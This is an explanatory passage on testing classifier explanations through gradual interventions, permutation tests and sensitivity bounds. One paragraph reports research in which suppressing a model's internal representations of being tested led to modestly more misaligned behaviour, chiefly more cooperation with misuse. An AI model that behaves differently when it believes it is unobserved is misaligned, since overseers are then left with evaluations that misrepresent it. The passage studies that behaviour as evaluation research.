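If a classifier uses a concept, its score should usually change as the concept becomes stronger or weaker. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* tests this on three classifiers that tell cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. An image-editing model then darkened the fur in photographs of light cats, using a stronger instruction for each successive version.

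The paper measures the average slope of the output, ignoring whether it rises or falls. The slope was 0.0010 for the ordinary classifier, 0.0025 for the one trained on dark cats and 0.0041 for the one trained on dark dogs. The two biased classifiers responded to fur colour about 2.5 and 4 times as strongly as the ordinary one. This fits their accuracy of below 50% on photographs that reversed the association between fur colour and animal.

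With only two versions of the image, the slope equals the absolute difference between their scores. Intermediate versions can reveal effects that this comparison misses. Grey hair is associated with old age, but platinum blond hair is a common dye choice among younger people. A classifier that estimates age might therefore give similar scores for black and platinum hair and a much higher one for grey. Comparing only black with platinum would suggest that hair colour has no effect on the score.

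A permutation test checks whether a classifier's output follows a gradual change in its input. Suppose five increasingly dark versions of a photograph score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Neighbouring scores differ by 0.1 on average. If we shuffle the scores into the order 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, the average difference rises to 0.275. Only two of the 120 possible orders, the rising one and the falling one, have an average as low as 0.1, so random noise would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

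The edits can fail. The paper shows two photographs in which the editing model couldn't change the background properly at any setting tried. The slopes for fur colour were also generally higher in ten photographs whose edits the researchers checked by hand than in the full set. Failed edits probably dilute the average, much as incomplete masking does.

A smooth response doesn't show that an intervention reaches every copy of the concept. In the earlier example with a copy in the side channel, reducing the named concept from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0 lowers the score evenly, from 0.70 to 0.55 and then to 0.40, but this captures only half of the true effect. If the classifier needs only one of two cues, gradually weakening one doesn't change the score while the other remains. A stronger intervention can also do more damage to other information, so the researcher should compare its effect with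 that of equally large changes in random directions.

The same uncertainty affects experiments on whether language models behave differently when their internal activity indicates a test. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported weakening three internal directions related to being tested or monitored in an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mostly through more cooperation with misuse, while random directions had smaller or no significant effects. The model also mentioned being tested less often, but Anthropic didn't report how much of the internal representation remained, and written statements are a poor guide to this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found correlations below 0.19 between internal signals of a test and written statements in six other models, although those models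 rarely mentioned tests at all. In May 2026, researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread looked for what remained in another model, Claude Opus 4.6, by translating its internal activity into text. In the three evaluations with enough test awareness to measure, measured awareness fell steadily as they weakened the representation more strongly, but they caution that their measure isn't calibrated, so it can't show what fraction was left. The full effect of test awareness could therefore be larger than the modest one Anthropic measured.

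### How strong would the leftover response have to be?

Statisticians can calculate how extreme an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain an effect. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether a hidden trait, rather than smoking, could explain why smokers had about nine times the risk of lung cancer that non-smokers had. They showed that the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The calculation doesn't rule out such a trait.

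As in the earlier regression without picture labels, the error from leaving out a clue is its effect on the score multiplied by how much it differs between the groups. Suppose the only leftover clue to religion is a mosque in the background. Let q be the difference in how often the clue appears in masked religious memes and in masked versions of their non-religious counterfactuals. Let u be the change in the classifier's score when the clue is present. The residual response is then uq, and the earlier identity becomes

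true effect = estimate + uq − D

where D is the collateral damage.

An attacker can help to estimate q. If it sees equal numbers of both kinds of masked meme and guesses "religious" whenever the clue is present, its accuracy is

a = ½ + q/2, so q = 2a − 1

If the attacker is right 80% of the time, q is 0.6. With a masking estimate of 0.10 and no collateral damage, the true effect is 0.10 + 0.6u.

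The recovery rate gives no information about u. One classifier might ignore the mosque, so u is 0 and the true effect is 0.10. Another might raise its score by 0.5 whenever it receives a picture with a mosque, which makes the true effect 0.40. Both classifiers give the same masking estimate, and the attacker is right 80% of the time for both, because its accuracy depends only on the masked memes.

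To get a range, the researcher has to assume a limit on how strongly the classifier uses the clue. The table shows the true effects compatible with a masking estimate of 0.10 if u can be positive or negative:

| Largest possible size of u | Attacker right 60% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 to 0.16 | −0.08 to 0.28 | −0.17 to 0.37 |
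| 1 | −0.10 to 0.30 | −0.50 to 0.70 | −0.80 to 1.00 |

The last row needs no assumption if the score is a probability, since a probability can't change by more than 1. But its ranges are too wide to be useful, and a raw score with no upper or lower limit has no finite range without an assumption. The same limits hold with many leftover clues if the first column is the largest difference between the scores of any two masked memes and the accuracy is that of the best possible attacker.

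Adding a clue can suggest a reasonable limit on the effect of the clues left after masking. Suppose a researcher adds mosques to the pictures in masked memes and the score rises by 0.3 on average. If the real leftover clues have no stronger effect than this, the true effect lies between −0.08 and 0.28, or between 0.10 and 0.28 if the clues can only raise the score. The researcher must mask the captions before adding the mosques. Otherwise, a classifier that needs only one cue might not respond to the mosque while the caption contains the word "Muslims", and the limit would be far too low.

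Whether the leftover clue matters depends on the conclusion. A claim that the true effect is below 0.20 would be false if the score rose by about 0.17 in response to the clue, because 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.17 is about 0.20. The test with added mosques found a response of 0.3, so that claim can't be relied on. For the claim that religion raises the score at all to be false, the clue would have to lower the score by about 0.17, which is much less plausible because the added mosques raised it.

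Uncertainty about collateral damage widens the range further. If control masks suggest that D is between −0.05 and 0.05, the range of −0.08 to 0.28 becomes −0.13 to 0.33.

Using the attacker's accuracy on ordinary memes could make q too low or too high. A stronger attacker might find clues that the first one missed, so 80% may be too low. But researchers usually have no counterfactual pairs, so they train attackers on ordinary religious and non-religious memes. Such an attacker can succeed by recognising topics that merely accompany religion, which would make q too high. It can also succeed by inferring the task label, so it is worth repeating the attack within task-label groups.
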